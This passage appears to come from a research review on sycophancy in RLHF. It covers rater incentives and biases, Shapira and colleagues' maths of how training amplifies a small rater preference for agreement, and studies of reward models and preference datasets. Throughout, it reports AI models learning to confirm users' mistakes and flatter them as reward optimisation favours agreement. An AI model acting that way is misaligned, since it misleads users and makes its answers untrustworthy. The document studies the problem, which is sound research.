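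The company can then tie pay to the results, using either a fixed bonus for raters who pass a threshold or a sliding scale that raises pay steadily with the score. Raters near a threshold may fail through bad luck, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. As the number of checks grows, both schemes approach the outcome the company would get if it could see the raters' care directly, but the sliding scale does so faster. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter under the sliding scale and to slightly less than half under the bonus.

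These results depend on the assumption that raters respond to money as the model predicts. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. Offering a randomly chosen group a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A rater who must write an explanation only when disagreeing with colleagues might likewise agree to save effort, which would look like deference.

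### How easily a label can change

Checking raters by repeating comparisons works only if careful people make the same choice twice. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with two public datasets in which people scored chatbot replies, or the harmfulness of prompts, on a 100-point scale. When the same person scored the harmfulness of two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

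Some people also scored identical replies differently at different times. One gave a chatbot's "Hi there!" greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the person had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, based on different considerations each time. For instance, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive another.

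Inconsistent raters also scored prompts as about 13 points less harmful, on average, than consistent raters did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in a particular direction. But raters who score most prompts close to 100 have little room to vary, so their high scores may be why they look consistent.

People can even fail to notice when someone else switches their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better of two AI answers in 20 comparisons. After some choices, participants had to explain their decision while looking at the answer they had supposedly picked. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected.

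Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by referring to Venus. When the page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Asking raters to explain their labels is therefore a weak check on whether they had good reasons for them.

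The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people missed. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website was right or felt awkward about contradicting the researcher. Wu rejects the idea that participants were simply doing what they thought the researcher wanted, but the experiment did not vary who was watching, so it can't show whether Wu is right.

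*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities changed their preferences. Like the other two studies, this shows that a label can depend on something other than the behaviour the rater is judging. None of the three is evidence of audience pressure. Unstable preferences may make raters easier to influence, but a rater's consistency doesn't show whether they are trying to please an audience.

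### Random errors and shared bias

Random errors largely cancel out over many labels, but a bias that raters share does not. Suppose two answers are equally good, so unbiased raters would choose each half the time. If raters make a fifth of their choices under conditions that make them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more agreeable answer, that answer's expected share rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, to 53%.

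| Number of labels | Typical error from chance | Expected share without the bias | Expected share with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 50% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 50% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 50% | 53% |

Chance can easily hide the three-point bias in a sample of 100 labels. With a million labels, chance hardly matters but the bias is as large as before, so collecting more labels only makes the developer more certain of the wrong figure. If raters do prefer one answer, random choices will weaken the apparent preference but can't reverse it, whereas a strong enough shared bias can.

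*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses this arithmetic to argue that raters' working conditions could affect AI models. It hypothesizes that people under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Raters might bring this stress from content moderation or develop it by reading prompts about abuse and self-harm. The resulting bias would come from the rater's own state rather than from audience pressure, but a bias towards pleasing the client would survive averaging in the same way.

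Raters who work in the same teams may also make similar errors. Nobody has measured this correlation among AI raters. If it were, for example, 0.1 within teams of 200, then by the formula for skating judges, the labels of 1,000 raters would contain only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

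Testing the reward model on new labels may not reveal the raters' bias. If the same raters supply the test labels, those labels will contain the same bias, and a reward model that has learned it will appear accurate.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but reports no measured effect. The audit would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how quickly and how strongly the answers validate the user. The proposed pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from successive training stages. It could show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether raters' stress caused any difference between the versions. Showing that would require either a controlled experiment or records of individual raters' work, which companies keep private.

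### The missing experiment on visible raters

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly varies whether AI preference raters are observed or identifiable. The closest studies changed the wording, the payment, the rater's beliefs about the AI, or the answer on the screen. Being watched may also make raters work more carefully and follow instructions more closely, so an experiment on visibility would need to separate these effects from audience pressure.

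Researchers could ask paid raters to compare pairs of answers to users who hold a false belief. One answer in each pair would agree with the user, and the other would politely correct them. Researchers would tell half of the raters, chosen at random, that the client will see their names next to their choices. The other half would rate anonymously. Within each half, researchers would tell some raters that the client mainly wants accurate answers and others that it mainly wants satisfied users. The pay, instructions and answers would otherwise be identical.

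The results might look like this, with invented figures for how often raters choose the agreeing answer:

| | Client wants accuracy | Client wants satisfied users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous raters | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Named raters | 28% | 39% | 11 points |

Anonymous raters also respond to the client's wishes, perhaps because they see it as part of the job. The extra five points among named raters are the effect of being identifiable. Some comparisons should have a clearly better answer unrelated to the user's beliefs, to show whether named raters are simply more careful. Others should involve users who are right, because a rater who prefers agreement with them may just prefer the true answer.

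The experiment would need about 450 raters in each of its four groups, or about 1,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect. This assumes that each person rates 20 pairs and that the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1. Beck and colleagues recruited a larger sample than this.

The same design could test other audiences by telling raters that colleagues, or the user, will see their choices.

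The experiment should also recruit working raters, because people who do a single task for a university have little reason to please the client. The researchers should truthfully tell the named group that the client will use their labels when offering further work. Anonymity may be harder to arrange, because raters whose employers monitor their computers might not trust a promise of it. An independent organisation would therefore have to collect the anonymous group's labels and give the client only the totals.

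## How does a small preference for agreement in the ratings grow in the model?

There is no experiment on raters' audiences, so the best evidence comes from existing preference labels. Researchers have checked whether these labels favour agreement and worked out how that would affect a model trained on them. The effect depends on how strongly the labels favour agreement and how hard the developer trains on them.

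### The first evidence, from Anthropic's labels

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

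Each *f* is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they have the same amount. Each *w* is a weight estimated from the labels. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between the two scores calculated from features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of labels it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

How well an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of whether a rater chose it. The effect was still small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that matched the user better and was otherwise equal would win at most about 56% of the time. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement.

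Part of this preference is harmless. If someone asks for a vegetarian recipe, an answer that respects that request is better. The analysis also covered every kind of prompt, not only those in which the user was mistaken. The formula holds truthfulness constant, but GPT-4 judged truthfulness and will have missed some errors. The labels show that raters liked answers that suited the user, but an unknown part of that preference was a taste for sycophancy.

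### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions, such as "sound can travel through a vacuum" and "all matrices are invertible", and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

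They scored the answers with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, its assistant at the time. The agreeing answer scored higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The comparison was uneven, because the correction was a short one written by a person and the agreeing answer was the best of thousands of attempts to get a high score. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

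Five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers, one agreeing with the user's misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters were not the users who held the false beliefs, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. When they chose wrongly, it is more likely that the answer persuaded them than that they wanted to please, although some may have taken the user's belief as evidence that it was true.

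### What happened when Anthropic's models were optimised

A reward model affects an assistant only when a developer uses its scores. The simplest way to use them is best-of-N selection: the language model writes N answers, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Sharma and colleagues tried this with up to 32 answers, and also tracked Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. They measured three behaviors: praising a piece of writing more when the user says they like it, adopting a wrong answer the user suggests, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

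Best-of-N selection made the model less likely to adopt wrong answers or repeat mistakes about poems, but during reinforcement learning, biased praise and mistakes about poems became more common. In another assistant, trained with a different reward model, biased praise and wrong answers increased, while mistakes about poems showed no clear trend.

Even where selection reduced sycophancy, it could have reduced it further. The researchers made a second version of the reward model by inserting a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before scoring it. This version consistently chose less sycophantic answers. In a harder test, they told a language model to agree with users and picked the best of 4,096 answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary Claude 2 reward model still picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical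 judge that always prefers the truth.

Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so some of it must come from the models' training text or from earlier stages of training. Anthropic trained the Claude 2 reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

### Preferred and rejected answers in advice

Many questions people ask an assistant have no correct answer to check against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined labels for advice of this kind, using 1,445 pairs of answers to requests for advice from three datasets and a random 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o marked whether each answer validated the user's feelings or views, whether it was indirect, and whether it accepted the user's framing of the problem.

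| | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: validation | 38% | 33% |
| Advice: indirectness | 58% | 54% |
| Advice: acceptance of framing | 18% | 19% |
| HH-RLHF: validation | 5% | 4% |
| HH-RLHF: indirectness | 47% | 41% |
| HH-RLHF: acceptance of framing | 55% | 55% |

The differences between preferred and rejected answers are small, and they are statistically significant for validation and indirectness but not for framing. Preferred answers validate the user 38% of the time, and rejected answers 33%. If the two answers in a pair were independent in this respect, only the preferred answer would validate the user in about 25% of pairs (0.38 × 0.67), and only the rejected one in about 20% (0.33 × 0.62). The validating answer would then be preferred in about 55% of the pairs where only one answer validates. Answers to the same request probably resemble each other, in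 which case fewer pairs differ and the true rate is somewhat higher.

These figures include people who deserved validation. One of the three advice datasets, UltraFeedback, also contains labels from an AI model instead of human raters. In the same study, AI models accepted the user's framing of a request for advice 28 percentage points more often than people did, but raters did not prefer answers that accepted it. This suggests that the labels do not explain all of the models' sycophancy.

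### How training multiplies a preference

Both studies found a preference for agreement of a few percentage points. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically why a model trained on such labels can become more agreeable by much more than a few points.

Their starting point is the trade-off in reinforcement learning between scoring highly and staying close to the base model, which here means the model as it was before this stage. Training tries to maximise

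average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β (beta) is the optimisation strength. The larger it is, the more reward matters relative to the distance from the base model, so training with a small β changes the model little.

At the best balance between the two terms, the developer can't gain by shifting a little more probability from one answer to another. The reward gained by the shift must equal the extra distance it adds. Working this out for every pair of answers gives a simple rule:

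trained probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often, and one has a reward one point higher. At strength β = 1, the trained model gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time. At β = 5, it does so more than 99% of the time.

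Now take a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Each answer has a weight, e^(β × reward). Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(agreement, weight) / Z

where "agreement" is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The covariance, which is calculated over the base model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when agreement and high reward go together in what the base model already writes. Because each answer either agrees or doesn't, the same change can also be written as

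p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here *p* is the share of the base model's answers that agree with the user, *m₁* is the average weight of agreeing answers, and *m₀* is the average weight of corrections. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when the base model agrees half the time. It is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, so training then has little agreement to amplify.

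When the optimisation is weak, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. The change in agreement is then approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × reward tilt

where the reward tilt is the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for corrections. For gentle training, the direction of the change depends only on whether the tilt is positive or negative.

### From raters' choices to the reward tilt

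The tilt has to come from somewhere, and the last step of the argument traces it to the labels. A comparison between two agreeing answers says nothing about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that a rater chooses the agreeing answer:

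ln(P / (1 − P))

This is zero when raters are evenly split, positive when they favour agreement and negative when they favour correction. Its average over all mixed pairs measures the raters' bias. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds that one answer beats the other. So if that model fits the raters' choices and the developer has unlimited labels, the average bias equals the reward tilt.

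This bias favours whatever the user believes, not one side of an argument. Raters could favour an answer that agrees with a user who overstates a risk and also one that agrees with a user who dismisses it, so a developer can't remove the bias just by including equal numbers of prompts from each side.

### A worked example

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of mixed pairs, close to the rates suggested by the advice data and the HH-RLHF analysis. The odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.22, and the log-odds are about 0.2. Suppose also that the base model agrees with a certain false belief 40% of the time, and that all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another.

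The base model's odds of agreeing are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Training at strength 1 multiplies these odds by the raters' odds of 1.22, giving 0.81, or a probability of about 45%. Training at strength 5 multiplies them by 1.22 five times, giving 1.82, or a probability of about 64.5%.

| Optimisation strength | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 40% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 64.5% |
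| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 97% |

The raters are almost evenly divided in every row. The model goes beyond their 55% preference for agreement because it is trained to get a high score, and an answer that scores slightly higher does so every time. Only the penalty for moving away from the base model limits the change.

The increase also depends on how often the base model agrees with the false belief. If it agreed only 1% of the time, training at strength 5 would raise this to 2.7%. The rise is less than two percentage points, but it would nearly triple the number of users who are told their mistake is correct.

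If a shared bias moves raters' choices only from 50% to 53%, the same model trained at strength 5 would agree 55% of the time instead of 40%.

Best-of-N selection can amplify a small preference even more, because it uses only the ranking of the answers, not the gaps between their scores. In this example every agreeing answer scores slightly higher than every correction, so the reward model picks an agreeing answer whenever there is one. With five answers to choose from, there is at least one 92% of the time. Real scores vary within each group, so many corrections would outscore many agreeing answers and the effect would be weaker.

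### Why a majority of raters doesn't settle the outcome

In the example, the model becomes more sycophantic when most raters prefer agreement, because all the answers in a group have the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this does not always happen when rewards vary within a group, since a few unusual answers can outweigh many ordinary ones.

The table applies their formulas to four invented cases. The base model agrees 40% of the time in all of them.

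| Case | Raters choose agreement | Reward tilt | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers in each group score the same | 55% | +0.20 | 45% | 64.5% |
| One correction in 20 is excellent | 71% | +0.90 | 58% | 8% |
| One agreeing answer in 20 is unusually persuasive | 29% | −0.90 | 24% | 83% |
| One agreeing answer in 10 is dreadful | 54% | −0.09 | 47% | 82% |

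In the case with excellent corrections, agreeing answers score 1, ordinary corrections score 0 and excellent corrections score 2. Most corrections are ordinary, so most raters prefer agreement, and mild training makes the model more agreeable. Strong training makes the model write almost nothing but excellent corrections, although they were only 3% of the base model's answers.

The case with persuasive agreement reverses the previous one and is more worrying. Raters choose the correction 71% of the time, so a developer who checked the labels would see no problem, and mild training would reduce sycophancy. But strong training selects for the few persuasive falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues produced such answers by keeping the best of 4,096 attempts to agree with a misconception.

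The case with dreadful answers illustrates the proof that a majority preference for agreement isn't sufficient for training to increase agreement. Raters choose ordinary agreeing answers over corrections 60% of the time, but choose dreadful agreeing answers only 1% of the time. The dreadful answers pull the average log-odds below zero, even though raters choose agreement in 54% of all mixed pairs. The negative average correctly predicts that very weak training will reduce agreement. But the reduction is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it reverses once the training strength passes about 0.1, because training can only stop the model from giving the dreadful answers, and raters like the agreeing answers that remain. In this case, the majority is a better guide than the average log-odds at any strength large enough to matter.

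To predict how training will change a model, a developer would therefore need to know the spread of the rewards, the strength of the optimisation and the outputs the base model already produces, as well as the average preference.

Raters' choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers and two corrections in which raters' preferences form a cycle. Raters choose one agreeing answer over the first correction 98% of the time, the first correction over the second 94% of the time, and the second correction over that same agreeing answer 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model slightly favours correction.

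They also prove that this can't happen if the bias is large compared with the reward model's errors. If the bias is small, the proof applies only when the errors are small too. Suppose no pair of answers splits raters more unevenly than 80 to 20, and the reward model's predictions stay in the same range. The proof then guarantees a positive tilt from a bias of 0.2 only if those predictions are wrong by less than 3.2 percentage points on average. With larger errors, the tilt may still be positive.

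### Measuring the tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues then looked for reward tilt in practice. In some conversations, the user asks a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and adds a hint, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user rejects the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

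Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. If they had favoured neither correction nor agreement, about half the prompts would have shown a positive tilt by chance. But on a large minority of prompts, a developer using these scores would be training a model to confirm a mistake.

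The model writing agreeing answers was told not to admit that the user might be wrong, which probably also made those answers more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might have been responding to this style, and they did not control for length or for how positive the answers were. A few prompts were also poor tests of false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would not be sycophantic.

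A second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers separated the prompts with a positive tilt from those with a negative one, then used best-of-N selection with a different language model that was not instructed to agree or correct. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the positive-tilt prompts and less sycophantic on the negative-tilt ones, as the theory predicts.

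The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so some connection was to be expected. The result is still useful because the two sets of answers came from different language models, which shows that the tilt wasn't limited to answers written specifically for the measurement. It also suggests why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects, since optimising against a single reward model can increase sycophancy on some prompts while reducing it on others.

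There is less evidence from full reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues compared one model before and after this training, across all the prompts together, and found that it was more sycophantic afterwards. Most of those prompts had a negative tilt, so counting the prompts with positive and negative tilts would not have predicted an overall increase. The tilt may have been stronger on the positive prompts, or the model's developers may have used a reward that favoured agreement more often.

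### What the theory assumes

The equations describe an ideal version of RLHF in which the developer has unlimited labels, the reward model can assign any score to any answer, and training reaches the exact balance between reward and distance from the base model. Real developers have limited labels and stop training before it reaches that balance, so the percentages in the worked example are not forecasts for any particular assistant.

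The optimisation strength, β, is also hard to compare between projects, because multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Shapira and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 100 in their calculations. At the upper end of that range, almost any consistent advantage in score would be decisive under the formula, but optimising a real model that strongly would also push it towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Those mistakes could increase or reduce sycophancy.

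### A tilt does not identify its cause

The theory takes the raters' choices as given, so a log-odds bias of 0.2 has the same effect whether or not an audience caused it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They propose a penalty for agreement that would cancel the effect whatever its source.

A reward tilt could appear even without biased raters. If a reward model can't tell true beliefs from false ones, it may learn that agreement is generally good from cases where the user was right, then give high scores to agreement with mistakes. This is realistic, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters' preference for validation was often greatest where agreement was appropriate. The theory leaves this possibility out by assuming that the reward model learns raters' preferences perfectly for every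 prompt. The tilt in the three public reward models therefore doesn't directly measure bias in the people who trained them.

Audience pressure could also do harm when raters still favour correction overall. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer in 40% of mixed pairs when they rate privately and in 45% when the client is watching. With a base model that agrees 40% of the time and an optimisation strength of 5, training on the private labels would reduce agreement to 8%, but training on the observed labels would reduce it only to 20%. Both models would be less sycophantic than the base model, but the one trained on observed labels would agree more than twice as often as the other. A developer could discover this effect only by comparing labels from raters who had different audiences.

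## Does it matter whether the rater is also the user?

In some rating projects, the person who typed the prompt chooses between the answers, and in others a stranger does. This difference could affect the reward tilt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and assistants are more sycophantic when users rate the answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do. If they are right, a developer could reduce sycophancy by having someone other than the user rate each conversation. Their experiments don't test this, because they used reward models that were already trained and didn't compare the two kinds of rater.

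### Sharing the user's belief and sparing the user's feelings

The conjecture depends on self-agreement, in which raters prefer an answer because it matches what they already think. A user who believes that muscle can turn into fat will still believe it when rating the answers. A stranger will favour an answer that agrees with the user for this reason only if they share that belief.

The size of the difference therefore depends on how common the belief is. Let *s* be the share of strangers who hold it, *a* the rate at which people who hold it choose the agreeing answer, and *b* the rate at which other people choose it. The agreeing answer's expected share of the choices is

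author-coupled labelling: a

independent labelling: s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose people who hold a mistaken belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other people choose that answer 30% of the time. If one in ten independent raters holds the belief, independent raters will choose the agreeing answer 35% of the time overall, compared with 80% for the users who hold it. If six in ten hold it, the independent raters' figure rises to 60%. Independent labelling should therefore help less when the mistake is more common.

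Strangers who don't share the user's belief may still choose the agreeing answer to spare the user's feelings, or because they have no view of their own and take the user's word for it. Users rating their own conversations have neither motive, because there is no other person to be kind to or defer to. If these motives were stronger than users' preference for answers that agree with them, strangers would produce the more sycophantic labels and the conjecture would be wrong.

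Users have their own motive, however. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may enjoy reading that they did not. This motive should matter more for advice about the user's conduct than for questions about muscle and fat.

Only one of these motives, kindness to the user, is clearly audience pressure. So a difference between author-coupled and independent labels would not show that raters were trying to please anyone, though it would still be useful to a developer.

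The argument also depends on users meaning what they write. A worker who has to invent a question may not believe the claim in it. If so, having written the prompt gives the worker no reason to prefer a response that agrees with the claim.

### Who wrote the prompts and who judged the answers

InstructGPT is the clearest example of labelling by people other than the users. OpenAI's customers submitted most of the prompts, and contractors ranked the answers. Customers' prompts could contain sensitive material, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether applicants for the labelling job agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive.

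Chatbot Arena works the other way round, since its visitors vote on answers to their own prompts.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers played the role of a user, is harder to classify. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect training data, likens Anthropic's way of gathering prompts to Meta's for Llama 2, in which annotators first wrote a prompt themselves. HH-RLHF is therefore author-coupled in form, but its crowdworkers were paid to talk with a model and may have asked for advice they didn't need or stated views they didn't hold.

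Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, includes ratings of answers both to supplied prompts and to the raters' own. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes how 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers. Raters began with prompts that the researchers supplied and then moved on to their own. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and the rater wrote every prompt after the first, so raters wrote at least half of the prompts even in conversations that opened with a supplied one.

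To keep raters from judging with the client in mind, Community Alignment instructed them to rely on their own opinion and added, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They had to pass attention tests, and people audited the explanations they wrote for their choices, so an employer was still checking their work.

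| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Type of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly OpenAI's customers | Contractors | Mostly independent |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers, in the role of a user | Author-coupled, perhaps without a real stake |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | The same visitors | Author-coupled |
| Community Alignment | Researchers for some opening prompts, raters for the rest | Paid raters | Mixed |

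Less information is available about recent commercial models. According to *Decoding Alignment*, the published description of Meta's Llama 4 mentions only that classifiers helped select high-quality prompts and responses.

### Agreeable answers in three datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment in the first part of their study. They took up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and scored each answer from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. In a test on 299 other answers, the grader agreed with the majority of three human judges 92% of the time on whether an answer's agreement with the user was inappropriate.

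For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. For Community Alignment, they split each choice among four answers into three pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Share of wins when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
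| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the others by excluding ties. It shows that when one answer was more agreeable, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured it equally often. The margin in HH-RLHF is larger only because it has fewer ties.

These totals include many users who were right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the claims by validity and subject. The table shows the margin in percentage points for four of the groups.

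| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The bottom row seems to support the conjecture. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who presumably often asked about their own lives, strongly preferred agreement with moral claims that the grader considered invalid, while raters in Community Alignment did not.

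HH-RLHF complicates this reading, because its crowdworkers apparently wrote their prompts too, yet showed little preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Perhaps they had less at stake than Arena's visitors. The results for consequential claims fit this idea. As the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People with a real problem may want agreement most when the problem is serious, while people playing a part may become more careful. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and nobody recorded which HH-RLHF workers were discussing their own lives.

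Some of the figures are also uncertain because, although every group in the table contains more than 100 comparisons, the smallest may contain only slightly more. With 100 comparisons and a typical number of ties, chance could move a margin by 11 to 15 points in either direction. The gap of almost 26 points between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment would still be too large to be explained by chance, but chance could explain the small margins in the other two datasets.

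### Why the datasets don't settle the question

Community Alignment is a poor example of independent labelling because its raters wrote so many of the prompts. If raters preferred agreement mainly because they wrote the prompts, Community Alignment's results should resemble Chatbot Arena's more closely.

The two projects differ in many other ways. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English. Its organisers asked raters to discuss something related to their values, and told them to be honest and ignore outside influences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such a project leads raters to think about values, while visitors to Chatbot Arena just vote for the answer they like.

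The answers also differ. Community Alignment mostly used one model, which was told to write several answers at once that represent diverse values. These answers may differ in religious or political outlook but agree with the user equally, which could explain why 70% of the pairs were ties. Chatbot Arena compares two models, and one may flatter users more than the other. If that model also gives better answers, its wins will look like a preference for flattery.

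Bhattacharjee and colleagues are cautious about the causes. Two other AI graders confirmed that the margin was positive in all three datasets and smallest in Community Alignment. The differences were smaller on a stricter measure that counts only unjustified agreement. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain such agreement in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and there was almost no difference in Community Alignment. The preference was stronger when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Self-agreement could explain this, because such users are probably surer of their beliefs, but a rater who is not the user could also react to the user's firm tone.

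A comparison within Community Alignment would avoid several of these problems, because the same people rated both prompts they had written and prompts the researchers supplied, under the same instructions. If they favoured agreement with false claims more often when the claims were their own, that would be better evidence for the conjecture than any difference between datasets. But the two kinds of prompt would still differ in subject, and a supplied prompt may not seem to come from a real person who could be hurt.

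### Judging replies about real and imagined conflicts

In three experiments in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned 2,405 people to receive sycophantic or critical replies. The first two experiments used imagined conflicts and the third used real ones, so comparing them gives some idea of whether people find sycophancy more appealing when they have a personal stake.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person asking for advice in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's response had supported the person. Participants did not know either verdict. They read one reply, which either supported or criticised what they had supposedly done, and answered questions in that role.

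In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Half of the models affirmed the person's actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the others disapproved.

The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
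|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People discussing their own conflicts rated sycophantic replies higher, as the conjecture requires. But it also implies that a personal stake should strengthen the preference, and here the preference was weaker. The difference in quality ratings between the first and third experiments could easily be chance, but the difference between the second and third is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

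The experiments differ in too many ways to show that a personal stake reduces the preference. Participants with imagined conflicts read a single reply, while those with real ones had a whole conversation. All four imagined disputes involved someone whom Reddit users had blamed, but some people in the third experiment had probably behaved well, so support was appropriate for them and the critical model was wrong. People may also have settled views about an old quarrel, which would make any reply less likely to change their minds.

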